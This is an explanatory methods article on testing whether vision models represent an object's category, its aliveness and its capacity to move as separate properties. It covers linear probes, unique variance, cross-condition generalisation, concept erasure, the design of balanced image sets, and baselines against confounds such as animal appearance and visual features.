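# Testing whether vision models represent what an object is, whether it is alive and whether it can move as separate properties

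## Category, animacy and the capacity to move

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers, which other software can use to name the objects in the picture, find similar pictures or steer a robot. Researchers examine those numbers to find out which object properties they represent. Three properties are hard to tell apart in this work: category, the kind of thing an object is; animacy, a loose word for what sets people and animals apart from other things; and movement capacity, whether things of that kind can move. A cat is an animal, is alive and can move, so if a model's numbers differ between cats and chairs, any of the three properties could be the reason.

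Five ordinary objects are enough to pull the properties apart.

| Object | Category | Alive? | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | animal | yes | yes, by itself |
| Tree | plant | yes | no |
| Car | vehicle | no | yes, with an engine and a driver |
| Wave | natural phenomenon | no | yes, through wind and water |
| House | building | no | no |

Here, the capacity to move means being able to go from place to place, so a tree with swaying branches doesn't qualify. Without the tree, the car and the wave, the last two columns of the table would agree on every row, as aliveness and the capacity to move do for many everyday things. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, compared people's ratings of objects on fifteen properties and found that aliveness was most closely related to naturalness, agency and the ability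 to move. In experiments by Shatek (2023), in *Understanding object categorisation through development*, adults sorted words and images by whether the thing was alive, and they found plants and moving natural things, which break this pattern, harder to classify. According to *Ignored in sight, out of mind*, people place plants between the clearly animate and the clearly inanimate, near cars and wind.

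Whether an object can move depends on its category, regardless of what it is doing in the photograph, so a sleeping cat and a parked car both count as able to move. Knowing an object's category is therefore enough to tell whether it is alive and whether it can move, but knowing those two properties is not enough to identify its category. A model could do well on movement capacity just by sorting objects accurately into categories.

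### What "animate" can mean

Studies of vision use "animacy" for at least three properties. Aliveness is whether a thing is a living organism, which is true of a tree but not of a robot dog. Animal appearance is whether it looks like an animal, living or not. Nonliving things made to resemble animals, such as a plush bear or a cow-shaped mug, are called lookalike objects here. Agency is whether people see the thing as acting on its own goals.

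In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022) had nineteen people rate 128 photographs for aliveness, animal appearance, agency, mobility and unpredictability, each on a scale from −10 to +10. The raters agreed most about animal appearance and least about agency, where they disagreed about robots. They also rated how animate each thing was, and agreed less on that than on any of the specific properties except agency. Their animacy ratings mostly followed their ratings of aliveness and agency, so a study that asks only about "animacy" measures a combination of the two, which each rater weights slightly differently.

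Aliveness also cannot be seen directly. Jozwik and colleagues point out that a visual system might instead represent something easier to detect that usually comes with life, such as looking like an animal. Similarly, activations in a vision model that seem to mark living things may instead mark fur and eyes.

The wording of rating questions also affects what they measure. Stoinski and colleagues measured agency by asking "Can the object act independently?", which does not mention goals, so a robot vacuum cleaner could score well. Their animacy ratings measure whether the object is "something that lives", which is aliveness.

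### Kinds of movement

Self-propelled motion has its source inside the moving thing. In *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, a review of experiments on motion and the impression of life, Parovel (2023) traces this idea from Aristotle to the psychologist Albert Michotte. When Michotte showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted, they described a crawling animal. Even newborns distinguish a shape that starts moving by itself from one that does not, provided they see it start. Natural forces cause the other kind of motion, as with waves, drifting clouds and a falling leaf. The capacity to move includes both kinds of motion. Cars don't fit neatly into either kind because they have their own engines but need a driver.

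Parovel lists cues for self-propelled motion, including sudden changes of direction, rising against gravity and keeping up speed where friction should slow an object. A still photograph shows none of them, because they are visible only in motion. Any information about movement capacity in a model's representation of a single photograph must therefore come from associations, learned in training, between how things look and what they do.

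Movability, a separate property, is whether a person can move an object, such as a cup. In the ratings that Stoinski and colleagues used, movability was associated with real-world size (the bigger the object, the harder to move), while movement capacity was associated with aliveness. Their paper uses "moveability" for movement capacity and "ability to be moved" for movability. Another useful term is "action effector", a thing with which people carry out actions, such as a hand. A hammer is an action effector that a person can move easily but that cannot move by itself.

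### Layers, activation vectors and four families of model

A network computes in stages, or layers. *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models* (Orlova, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) sets out the steps in the vision transformer, now the dominant design. The network cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and passes all the lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention combines information across patches, a small two-layer network then reworks each patch's list separately, and the block adds both results to its input. Older convolutional networks, such as AlexNet from 2012, slide small filters over the image instead, and their first layer detects little beyond edges and colours.

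An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 lists of numbers at every block. Most tests need a single list per image, so researchers average over the patches or take one extra list, the class token, that the network keeps for the image as a whole. The result is that layer's activation vector for the image. In *DiRGeo*, for example, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) represented each image by one such vector and repeated their analysis at several depths in three kinds of model. The models stay frozen throughout, meaning their internal settings do not change.

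A test that uses only a model's final layer can miss a property present in a middle layer. Early layers hold low-level structure, and deeper ones hold more of what the picture is about. Orlova and colleagues improved action recognition in video by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points when they used features from four depths of a frozen model instead of the last layer alone.

The information in the vectors also depends on how the model was trained, and four families of model recur in this research. The first learns to predict the names that human annotators gave to images. AlexNet, for example, learned from ImageNet, a large hand-labelled collection. The second learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known of these models, learned to match each image with its own caption among many others. According to *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a later model of this type, SigLIP 2, was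 trained on more than 40 billion pairs. The third family learns from unlabelled images. Some of these models learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and others, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, learn to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The fourth family applies such methods to video, and the model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) was trained on unlabelled video from across the internet.

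None of the four model families is trained directly on aliveness or movement capacity. Labels give object kinds, captions include verbs and video shows things moving, but video-trained models do not always do best on movement. Orlova and colleagues froze five models, put the same small trainable module on top of each and tested them on recognising actions in clips. DINOv3, trained on images alone, reached 66.9 per cent and SigLIP 2 reached 65.0, against 62.7 for the video-trained model and 61.6 for the label-trained one. The video-trained model did lead in tracking points from frame to frame. Recognising actions in clips with an extra trained module is very different from reading movement capacity off a still picture of a car, but the result is a reason to test the families rather than guess which does best.

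### Four claims of dissociation

The statement that a model dissociates aliveness from movement capacity can mean four things, which differ a good deal in strength.

In the weakest sense, a model represents two properties separately if researchers can read out both. They usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation vector *x* by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes if the total *w·x + b* is above zero. They train it on some images and test it on others. Success shows that the activations contain the information in some form, but not that they represent the two properties separately. On a set made up of cats and houses, a probe for aliveness and a probe for movement capacity receive identical training answers and become the same probe. Using more varied images is not enough to solve this problem. When Jozwik and colleagues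 drew 128 photographs at random from a pool built to include unusual combinations of properties, the most strongly related pair of properties still correlated at 0.64, so they then selected images by algorithm, which reduced the highest correlation to 0.36.

A stronger claim is that each property explains something the other does not. Here the researcher predicts the system's responses from both properties together, then leaves one out and sees how much worse the prediction becomes. That loss is the unique variance of the missing property:

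unique variance of movement capacity = R²(both properties) − R²(aliveness alone)

where R² is the share of the variation in the responses that the prediction captures. Suppose aliveness alone captures 30 per cent, movement capacity alone 28, and the two together 35. Movement capacity then has 5 per cent to itself and aliveness 7, and the remaining 23 could belong to either. Large shared portions are normal. They grow as researchers add more related properties, until nothing has much unique variance left, and Stoinski and colleagues gave up the measure for this reason. For each of their fifteen properties they instead averaged its added contribution over all 2¹⁴ combinations of the other fourteen. Neither method protects against a property that nobody rated. If people move and have faces, and faces are missing from the analysis, movement capacity can collect the credit for faces.

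Cross-condition generalisation is a stricter test, because a read-out learned on one kind of object has to work on another. A researcher trains a movement probe only on living things, such as cats and fish against trees and mushrooms, then tests it on cars and waves against houses and tables. A probe that had only learned to detect fur and fins would classify every non-living thing as unable to move and score 50 per cent on a balanced set, which is chance. A high score means that whatever distinguishes things that move from things that don't among living things also does so among non-living things. Aliveness cannot easily explain this result, because it does not vary within either group.

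The hardest claim to establish is that removing one property leaves the other intact. Concept erasure changes the activation vectors so that no linear probe can recover a given property, such as aliveness. In the simplest version, the researcher trains a linear probe for aliveness, scales its weights to a vector *w* of length one, replaces every activation vector *x* with *x − (w·x)w*, and repeats with new probes until they do no better than guessing. If a probe for movement capacity still works afterwards, the model's representation of movement capacity did not depend on the linearly recoverable information about aliveness. If the movement probe fails, the result is harder to interpret. When most living things in the image set can move, the direction found for aliveness points partly along the direction for movement, so erasing it damages both properties even in a model that represents them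 separately.

Erasing all information about fine-grained category cannot test whether a model represents movement capacity separately. Every member of a category has the same capacity to move, so the label for movement capacity is the sum of the labels for categories that can move, such as cat and car, leaving out those that cannot, such as tree. An erasure that removes every linear trace of each category therefore also removes every linear trace of movement capacity, in any model. Researchers can instead erase movement capacity and check that a probe can still tell cats from dogs, or erase only a broad class such as "animal".

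### Where and when the brain responds

Much of the research compares models with the human visual cortex. Early visual cortex, at the back of the head, handles local features, and in the recordings of Jozwik and colleagues, images there grouped by shape and colour. Further forward is occipitotemporal cortex, which responds to objects. Its ventral part, on the underside of the brain, contains the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. Its lateral part, on the outer side, contains the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies. Labels vary between papers. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (Thorat, Proklova and Peelen, 2019) found that agency and animal-like visual features explained separate parts of the response in ventral temporal cortex, by which it means a portion of the underside.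 Jozwik and colleagues assign two lateral areas to the "dorsal" stream.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. Stoinski and colleagues analysed fMRI data recorded every 1.5 seconds from voxels, cubes of the brain two millimetres across. This method is good at showing where a response occurs but poor at showing when, because blood takes several seconds to react. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. Using 64 electrodes and a thousand readings a second, Jozwik and colleagues could tell which of two images a person was viewing from 43 milliseconds after it appeared, and most accurately at 197 milliseconds. However, EEG locates responses only roughly because the skull blurs the signal.

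Either way, the experimenter gets a list of numbers for each image, such as the responses of 100 voxels in one region or 64 electrodes at one instant, and can test the same four claims on it as on an activation vector. A frozen model gives the same vector every time it processes an image, but a brain's response varies, so experimenters repeat the measurement and average. Stoinski and colleagues averaged over twelve photographs of each of 720 objects. This reduces noise but loses whatever was particular to one photograph, such as whether a cat was asleep.

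## Choosing images that separate the three properties

All of these tests compare responses to different pictures, so the choice of pictures limits what we can conclude. An ordinary photo collection works poorly because it contains few things like trees, which are alive but can't move around, or waves, which move but aren't alive. Jozwik and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier brain study that used a wide range of common things. Many of these things scored low on every property related to animacy, and many others scored high on all of them.

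THINGS, a public database of photographs for research, shows how closely being alive and being able to move can overlap in an image collection. It covers 1,854 kinds of object, and *THINGSplus*, an extension that added ratings and categories, lists 177 animals, 47 plants and 70 vehicles among them. If we assume that all the animals and vehicles can move, that all the animals and plants are alive, and that the other 1,560 objects are neither alive nor able to move, the correlation between aliveness and the ability to move is about 0.72. A classifier that answered "can move" for every living thing and "cannot move" for everything else would be right about 1,737 objects, or 94 per cent, and wrong only about the plants and vehicles. The count is crude because the 1,560 include vegetables and body parts, which are hard to assign, but a probe's high score on such a collection would clearly prove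 very little about whether a model represents the two properties separately.

The labels can also cause problems. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), which compares brains with neural networks, labels a picture as animate if WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, places the object under "animal". By that rule a tree is inanimate, and because animacy is defined by category, no choice of photographs can separate the two.

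### Crossing life with movement

The most direct remedy is to fill all four combinations of the two properties with equal numbers of pictures.

| | Can move | Cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | cat, fish, bird | tree, mushroom, coral |
| Not alive | wave, cloud, car | rock, house, chair |

If half the living things and half the non-living things in an image set can move, knowing whether something is alive doesn't help predict whether it can move, so the correlation between the two labels is zero.

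Shatek built experiments on this idea. Adults looked at still pictures of natural and artificial things, some able to move and some not. The living things that couldn't move were plants, and the non-living things that could move included waves. Participants sorted the pictures by whether they showed something alive or by whether they showed something that could move, while EEG recorded their brain activity. Using both tasks is a sensible precaution with people, because the answer someone is preparing to give can also affect the recording. A frozen model doesn't perform a sorting task, so it doesn't need this precaution.

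Nothing artificial is alive, so a set of natural and artificial things can't cover every combination of properties. If the non-living half of the set consists of cars and houses, a probe for aliveness may only have learned to tell natural things from manufactured ones. It is therefore safer to test aliveness among natural things alone, such as by comparing fish with waves or trees with rocks. Either kind works for testing the ability to move, such as by comparing cars with houses or waves with rocks.

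Object category needs room in the design as well. If every living thing that cannot move is a tree, then "alive but unable to move" and "tree" are the same label. Each cell needs several categories, preferably enough that a researcher can keep some of them out of training and test on them later. Corals are especially useful because they are animals that stay in one place, so they separate movement capacity from the category "animal". (Unfortunately they also look very little like animals, and *THINGSplus* has coral as the least typical member of that category.)

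Another weakness of the cell for living things that cannot move is that people don't consider plants fully alive. Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, analysed ratings of 1,200 English words on a scale from non-living to living. Expressed out of 100, animals averaged 96, plants 60, non-living natural things 20 and artefacts 17. Westbury suggests that plants score lower than animals because we often meet them in an inanimate form.

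In a balanced grid, the correlation between being alive and being able to move is zero with biological labels. It rises to about 0.3 if the labels are replaced with Westbury's four average ratings, using natural things to stand in for waves and artefacts for houses. Biological labels are better for testing whether a model represents aliveness, while ratings are better for testing whether it matches what people think.

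### Letting an algorithm pick the pictures

Filling a grid by hand gets harder as the number of properties grows. Jozwik and colleagues studied five properties, which make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and built their image set in four steps.

1. Eleven people received a grid of all 32 combinations and wrote down kinds of object to fit each one. They managed 29 combinations and came up with 100 kinds of object, "humanoid robot" and "animal robot" among them.
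2. The researchers collected three colour photographs of each kind from the internet, 300 in all, with natural backgrounds.
3. Twenty-six other people rated these photographs on each of the five properties.
4. A genetic algorithm chose 128 of the 300 photographs.

A genetic algorithm starts with many random selections of pictures, scores each one, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation. The researchers scored each selection by the highest correlation between any two of the five properties, with lower scores being better. They added a penalty for using more than two pictures from one category and another for leaving out human faces or bodies. After 10,000 generations, the highest correlation had fallen to 0.36. The final 128 pictures cover 68 categories and 26 of the 32 possible combinations of the properties.

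Asking people to fill the grid was useful because it produced objects that a researcher might not have thought of and revealed which combinations may not exist. The algorithm searched for the 128 pictures with the lowest correlations between properties in one group's ratings, so some of the low correlation it found will be due to chance in those ratings. Because the correlations would probably be somewhat higher in a second group's ratings of the same pictures, anyone copying the method should recompute them with new raters. Jozwik and colleagues did recruit new people for the experiments themselves.

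The set is deliberately unlike everyday life. Most of its pictures lie near the boundary between animate and inanimate things, with few clear examples of either, and Jozwik and colleagues say this is why brain responses to it did not form the two clusters found in earlier work. The set has at most two pictures per category, too few to train a probe for object category, and its 128 pictures are few for training any probe on activation vectors with hundreds of numbers. It works better for comparing patterns of similarity, and *Five animacy dimensions and the CLIP model explain complementary components* (Jozwik, Cichy and Kriegeskorte, 2025) reused it this way to test a version of CLIP.

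### What a correlation costs

A correlation of 0.36 is still not zero, so it helps to know how much harm it does. Suppose a researcher predicts some response, such as one number in the activation vector, from aliveness and movement capacity together. The uncertainty of the estimated effect of movement capacity is

variance of the estimate = noise / (n × spread × (1 − r²))

where *n* is the number of pictures, the spread is the variance of the movement ratings across those pictures, and *r* is the correlation between the two properties. The reason for the last term is that aliveness already predicts a share *r²* of the movement ratings. Only the remaining share, 1 − r², can show what movement capacity does by itself.

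The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if the two properties were uncorrelated. Dividing the number of pictures by this factor gives the number that would be equally informative if the properties were uncorrelated.

| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | What 128 pictures are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (chosen by the algorithm) | 1.15 | 111 |
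| 0.64 (chosen at random) | 1.69 | 76 |
| 0.72 (rough count for THINGS) | 2.08 | 62 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 24 |

So the algorithm improved the result about as much as adding 35 pictures would. That is useful in brain scanning, where each picture takes scanner time, but less so for a model, where a researcher could add more pictures instead. Adding pictures does not help, however, if the correlation is close to 1.

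The table also understates the variance inflation for any set with more than two properties. With five, the inflation for each property depends on how well the other four together predict it, and they can predict it better than any one of them does alone. If every pair among the five correlated at 0.36, the variance inflation factor would be 1.33 instead of 1.15, and at 0.64 it would be 2.28. An algorithm that minimises only the highest pairwise correlation doesn't control this directly. Minimising the largest variance inflation factor would be better and would need only a small change to the score.

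How widely the pictures vary on each property also matters. In the Jozwik set, only three pictures had a positive agency rating: two adults and a foetus late in pregnancy. Agency in this set is therefore nearly equivalent to being human, whatever its correlations with the other properties. Jozwik and colleagues give the example of comparing colour with orientation using pictures that cover every hue but differ in tilt by only a few degrees. Colour would seem more important simply because it varied more.

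### Ratings for 1,854 objects

Researchers who want many more pictures can start from published ratings. For *THINGSplus*, people saw each object's name with a picture of it and rated, on seven-point scales, whether it was "something that lives" (aliveness), whether it was "something that moves" (movement capacity) and how easy it was to move (movability). Each object received about forty responses per scale before the researchers removed careless ones. The averages are very stable, with correlations between two halves of the responses of 0.99 for aliveness and 0.97 for movement capacity. The movement capacity ratings also correlated at 0.91 with those in an older database that asked about "showing movement".

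The wording "something that moves" doesn't distinguish a cat from a car or a wave, so a study of self-propelled motion would need additional ratings. All the raters lived in the United States, and it's unclear how far their judgements would hold elsewhere.

Researchers should compute the correlation between aliveness and movement capacity for the objects they select, since it depends heavily on the selection. Across the whole database it is probably high, as the rough count suggests. A balanced subset can bring it close to zero, but the smallest cell limits the subset's size. With 47 plants, a four-way grid can hold at most 47 kinds of object per cell unless it includes fruit and vegetables, and it is unclear whether harvested produce, such as a carrot on a chopping board, counts as alive.

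Natural things that move are even scarcer. The THINGS team looked for pictures of one prominent object and avoided scenes such as beaches, so the set has few pictures of waves and clouds. Researchers can add photographs from another source, but these may differ in sharpness, colour and framing, and a probe can detect those differences as easily as the capacity to move.

### One picture, two objects

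Equal cells and low correlations do not remove the visual differences between cats and chairs. Visual anagrams address this problem by using a single image that looks like one object upright and another when rotated. They are made with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, for example once for a dog in the upright image and once for a boot in the rotated image, and the program averages the two estimates so that the finished image fits both descriptions.

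Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, paired every label on a list of animals with every label on a list of inanimate objects and tried three rotations for each pair. From several thousand images they kept six that people could recognise both ways: dog and boot, duck and aeroplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, horse and boat. Both readings of each image come from the same pixels, so they share the same texture and curvature.

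In several of Boger and Firestone's experiments, people searched for a target among other anagrams. They found it roughly 80 to 120 milliseconds faster when it was an animal among inanimate objects, or an inanimate object among animals, than when everything on the screen was of one kind. Rotation changes the direction of edges and the proportions of the outline, so Boger and Firestone repeated the search with plain silhouettes of the same images, and the advantage disappeared (2 milliseconds). There was also no advantage when written words replaced the pictures, so the effect is unlikely to come only from knowing what a dog is.

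These results are good evidence that people's visual processing responds to something beyond texture and curvature, but it is less certain what that is. Boger and Firestone acknowledge that every pair in the set also changes from natural to manufactured, and they suggest trees, rocks and lakes for future work. One reviewer of *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* objected that rotating an image still changes the arrangement of its shape features. Another gave the example of a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. The set of six images is also very small.

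Three pairs in the set change aliveness but keep the capacity to move: duck and aeroplane, sheep and car, and horse and boat. Three others change both properties: dog and boot, elephant and sofa, and rabbit and shoes. If a model's activations change by a similar amount in both groups, movement capacity is probably not adding much, although three pairs in each group can support only a tentative conclusion. No pair changes movement capacity alone. Testing that would require new anagrams, such as a cat that turns into a tree or a car that turns into a house.

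Testing a model with anagrams also requires two checks that aren't needed when testing people. The first is whether the model recognises both readings, which is easy to test with CLIP by seeing whether each version matches the right caption. The second is how much rotation alone changes the activation vector. A vision transformer encodes each patch's position in the image, so turning any picture by 90 degrees will change its activations. Rotating ordinary photographs by the same angles would give a baseline.

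### Shape, texture and background

Most studies will use ordinary photographs, in which animals look very different from other things. Earlier research has distinguished animate from inanimate objects using only colour statistics, curvature or simple shape features. Animals tend to be curvier than furniture, and curvature may explain some effects that researchers had attributed to animacy.

Standard corrections remove only some of the visual differences between images. In *Animate Categories Show Higher Cross-Duration Representational Selectivity in Ventral Occipitotemporal Cortex*, Wang and Lu (2026) converted 256 pictures to grey, cropped them to one size and matched their brightness, but they point out that the pictures still differed in shape, texture, fine detail and the arrangement of parts.

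Wang and Lu also examined how much the pictures within a category resemble one another, which is a less obvious confound. Human heads, for example, share an outline and a layout of features, while tools come in many forms. A uniform category is easier for any classifier to learn, so a probe may do better on animals for reasons unrelated to life or movement. They measured resemblance using edge directions, filters that respond to stripes of different widths and angles, and features from ResNet50, a convolutional network. Resemblance explained part of the advantage that animate categories had in their brain data, especially when the set included human heads, but not all of it.

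Jozwik and colleagues dealt with visual differences after choosing their pictures, by including AlexNet's first layer in the analysis as an alternative explanation. Such an early layer cannot rule out the influence of curvature or overall shape. They recommend that future versions of their image-selection algorithm account for low-level features. Going further and rejecting any set in which a simple classifier can predict movement capacity from colour and edges would take little extra work.

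Animals often stand on grass and cars on roads, so a model could pass a test for movement capacity by representing roads. To check for this, researchers can cover the object in each photograph and train the same probe on what is left. If the probe still predicts whether the hidden object can move, the backgrounds contain enough information to predict it. The check fails when the object fills the whole frame, as waves and clouds often do.

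### Odd pictures and divided raters

Unusual combinations of properties lead to unusual pictures. The Jozwik set includes a heart, a disembodied eyeball, a foetus and a person on life support, and the researchers count 10 of its 128 pictures as unusual. Volunteers did not report finding them upsetting, but a model may have seen few such images in training. If it cannot recognise an eyeball on its own, its response is weak evidence of how it represents aliveness. Researchers could check recognition first, then repeat the analysis without the unusual pictures to see how much the results depend on them.

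A picture of a human shadow produced the least agreement, probably because people could not tell whether to judge the shadow or the person casting it. Across all the pictures, ratings from different people correlated at 0.6 on average, while repeat ratings by the same person correlated at 0.89, so most of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion rather than carelessness.

Averaging ratings hides disagreement between raters. A robot's average agency rating could be near zero because every rater was unsure or because half considered it an agent and half did not. The image set would have the same correlations in both cases, but in the second the average would not describe any rater's opinion.

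The wording of the question can distort ratings even more. In one set of ratings that Westbury analysed, students rated words on a scale from inanimate to animate and gave giraffes and babies about 50 out of 100, about the same as snow. For the words that also had living/non-living ratings, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.60.

Finally, a rating of an object may not fit a particular photograph of it. *THINGSplus* lists fish both as a sea animal and as the most typical seafood, so a trout in a river and a fillet on a plate could get the same high rating for aliveness. Ratings of movement capacity have the same problem, since the fillet can't move. The surest remedy is to have people rate the actual photographs, as Jozwik and colleagues did. For larger sets, the naming data in *THINGSplus* can serve as an easier first filter. Of the 1,854 objects, 1,119 have at least ten photographs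 that half or more of the people named with the expected word.

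## Probing a model for the capacity to move

Once pictures have been rated for capacity to move, a researcher can train a linear probe to predict the ratings from a model's activation vectors. Probes can easily score high, but the scores are hard to interpret, so most of the work is ruling out other explanations for them.

### Extracting the vectors and fitting the probe

Suppose the set has 400 kinds of object, half of them able to move, and ten photographs of each. The procedure is as follows.

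1. Run all 4,000 photographs through the frozen model and save the output of every layer.
2. Average the patch vectors, which leaves one activation vector per photograph at each layer.
3. Shift and rescale each number in the vectors so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the training photographs.
4. Divide the 400 objects, not the photographs, into five groups. Train the probe on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group.
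5. Choose the layer and the probe's settings using the training groups only.

The most important step is to hold out whole objects, so that no object appears in both the training and test photographs. If the researcher splits the photographs at random, some photographs of nearly every object end up in training, and the probe can memorize that dogs move and sofas don't instead of learning anything general about movement. Holding out whole objects tests the probe on kinds of thing whose labels it has never seen. The sample size should also be counted in objects, because 4,000 photographs of 400 objects contain only 400 independent labels. Error bars should therefore come from resampling objects.

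The choice of layer also affects the score. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. They compared the final block's output, the usual choice, with earlier blocks and with intermediate results inside each block. The best location beat the usual one by up to 10 percentage points and was most often inside the block's small two-layer network, just after its non-linear step. Always probing that spot in the final block helped in 63.7 per cent of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest on the datasets where the models scored worst, such as doodles, and small for DINOv3 (0.4 points on average for one model size).

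Odonnat and colleagues picked each best location by its test score and describe the result as an upper bound. Picking this way biases the score upward, and with few objects the bias can be large. A probe at chance has a standard error of about 8 points on a test of 40 objects, so the best of 24 unrelated layers would reach about 65 per cent by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

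Averaging over patches also has a weakness. If a dog is lying on a sofa, the average mixes something that can move with something that can't. Detection transformers, which find and label the separate objects in a picture, avoid this by producing one vector per candidate object. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (Kim, Samplawski and Marlin, 2026) used those vectors to read each object's distance from the camera, and the same approach would work for the capacity to move.

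The usual probe is a logistic regression. With *y* = +1 for objects that can move and −1 for the rest, training looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The first term penalises wrong and low-confidence answers. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly. Regularisation matters because the vectors are long and there are few objects. A linear probe on vectors of *d* numbers can fit practically any labels on up to *d* + 1 examples. One common version of CLIP produces 1,024 numbers per image, so if the researcher averages the vectors from each object's ten photographs, the probe could classify the 320 training objects perfectly even if their labels were random.

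*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trains a linear probe to tell altered images from originals, using regularised logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation, with both versions of an image kept in the same fold. A nonlinear classifier beat the linear probe by at most 0.02 in any fold, which is good evidence that a linear probe was enough. The same comparison is worth running for movement capacity.

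### Baselines

A score means little until we know what a system with no knowledge of movement would get. Three baselines cover the most likely alternatives.

The first is the same probe trained on an early layer, where the vectors mostly encode colours and edges. If that probe scores 75 per cent and the best deep layer scores 80, most of the deep layer's accuracy may come from simple visual differences between the pictures.

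One baseline for a probe is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Probes on such networks score above chance because the networks still pass on brightness, colour and layout in scrambled form. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) probed models for many object attributes on a scale where guessing scores zero. A trained SigLIP model averaged 50.1 and an untrained copy averaged 15.4.

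The third baseline shuffles the labels among objects, with all photographs of an object sharing its new label, so "dog" might count as unable to move and "sofa" as able. If the probe is trained on some photographs of each object and tested on others, any score above 50 per cent comes from memorising objects. When the test objects are absent from training, the score should average 50 per cent. If it doesn't, something has leaked between the training and test sets, such as duplicate photographs filed under two names.

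### How knowing only "animal" scores 90 per cent

None of these baselines rules out the most important confound, which is that a probe for movement capacity may detect only animals. If a test set has 100 objects that can move, 80 of them animals and 20 of them vehicles and waves, and 100 objects that cannot move, none of them animals, a probe that detects only animals will be wrong about just the vehicles and waves and score 90 per cent. An early layer, an untrained network and shuffled labels would all score well below that, because the high score depends on the trained model's ability to detect animals.

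Looking only at the 120 objects that are not animals helps, provided the researcher uses the right measure. The probe calls all of them still and is right about 100, so its accuracy is 83 per cent even though it misses all 20 movers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on movers and on still things, is 50 per cent.

Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen mover gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen still thing, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. For a rule based only on "animal" it equals

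½ + ½ × (share of movers that are animals − share of still things that are animals)

which here is ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. In work on the privacy of medical images, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this value the imputation ceiling. If a movement probe scores clearly above it on new objects, the vectors must contain something about movement beyond the label "animal". A score below the ceiling settles nothing. In chest X-rays that He and colleagues had processed to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a classifier for tubes reached 0.804, under the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would allow. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, a classifier still reached 0.771. For movement capacity, the equivalent is to compute the AUROC among non-animals alone.

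### Training on living things and testing on the rest

Cross-condition generalisation is a stricter test. Here it means training the probe on animals and plants and testing it on non-living things. A probe that detects only animals, which scored 90 per cent on the mixed set, drops to 50 per cent on a balanced test of vehicles and waves against furniture and rocks. The researcher should then train a probe on the non-living things and test it on animals and plants.

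An accuracy of 50 per cent can also come from a badly placed threshold. Suppose the model represents the capacity to move along one direction, but gives all non-living things lower values than living things. A threshold learned on animals and plants might lie above every car and every rock. The probe would classify them all as unable to move, even though it scored the cars higher than the rocks. AUROC depends only on ranking, so for cars against rocks it would be near 1 for this probe and near 0.5 for a probe that detects animals.

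Scores well below 50 per cent are also possible. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), which applies the method to human brain recordings, treats such scores as a sign that the direction has flipped between conditions. With pictures, a probe trained on animals and plants might learn to tell brown from green. It would then classify rocks and wooden chairs as able to move, and blue waves as unable to.

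Ordinary held-out scores for living things and for non-living things are worth reporting next to the cross-condition score, because the three together distinguish cases that no single score can.

| Living things, new objects | Non-living things, new objects | Trained on one, tested on the other | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | One direction serves both |
| High | High | Chance | Separate cues for animals and for vehicles or waves |
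| High | Chance | Chance | The model tells animals from plants and little else |

A model could still pass the test in the first row by representing shape rather than the capacity to move, because cats, fish and cars are all longer than they are tall and have a front end. Waves don't have this shape, so scoring them separately from vehicles is a simple check.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a finer version of cross-condition generalisation, which Bernardi and colleagues introduced in 2020. There are eight conditions, four on each side. The probe trains on three conditions per side and is tested on the remaining pair, and the score is averaged over all 4 × 4 = 16 choices of pair. For movement, the conditions could be mammals, fish, vehicles and waves against trees, mushrooms, furniture and rocks. This is easier than the living-to-non-living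 test, because the training set always includes at least one non-living mover. Its advantage is that eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the movement split can be compared with 34 others. If an arbitrary split, such as mammals, trees, vehicles and rocks against the rest, generalises just as well, the movement split is not special.

A geometric version of the method measures the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors. One is the average vector for animals minus the average for plants, and the other is the average for non-living things that move minus the average for non-living things that stay still. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) calls a measure of this type the parallelism score. A cosine near 1 means that going from "still" to "moving" shifts the vector in the same direction whether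 or not the thing is alive.

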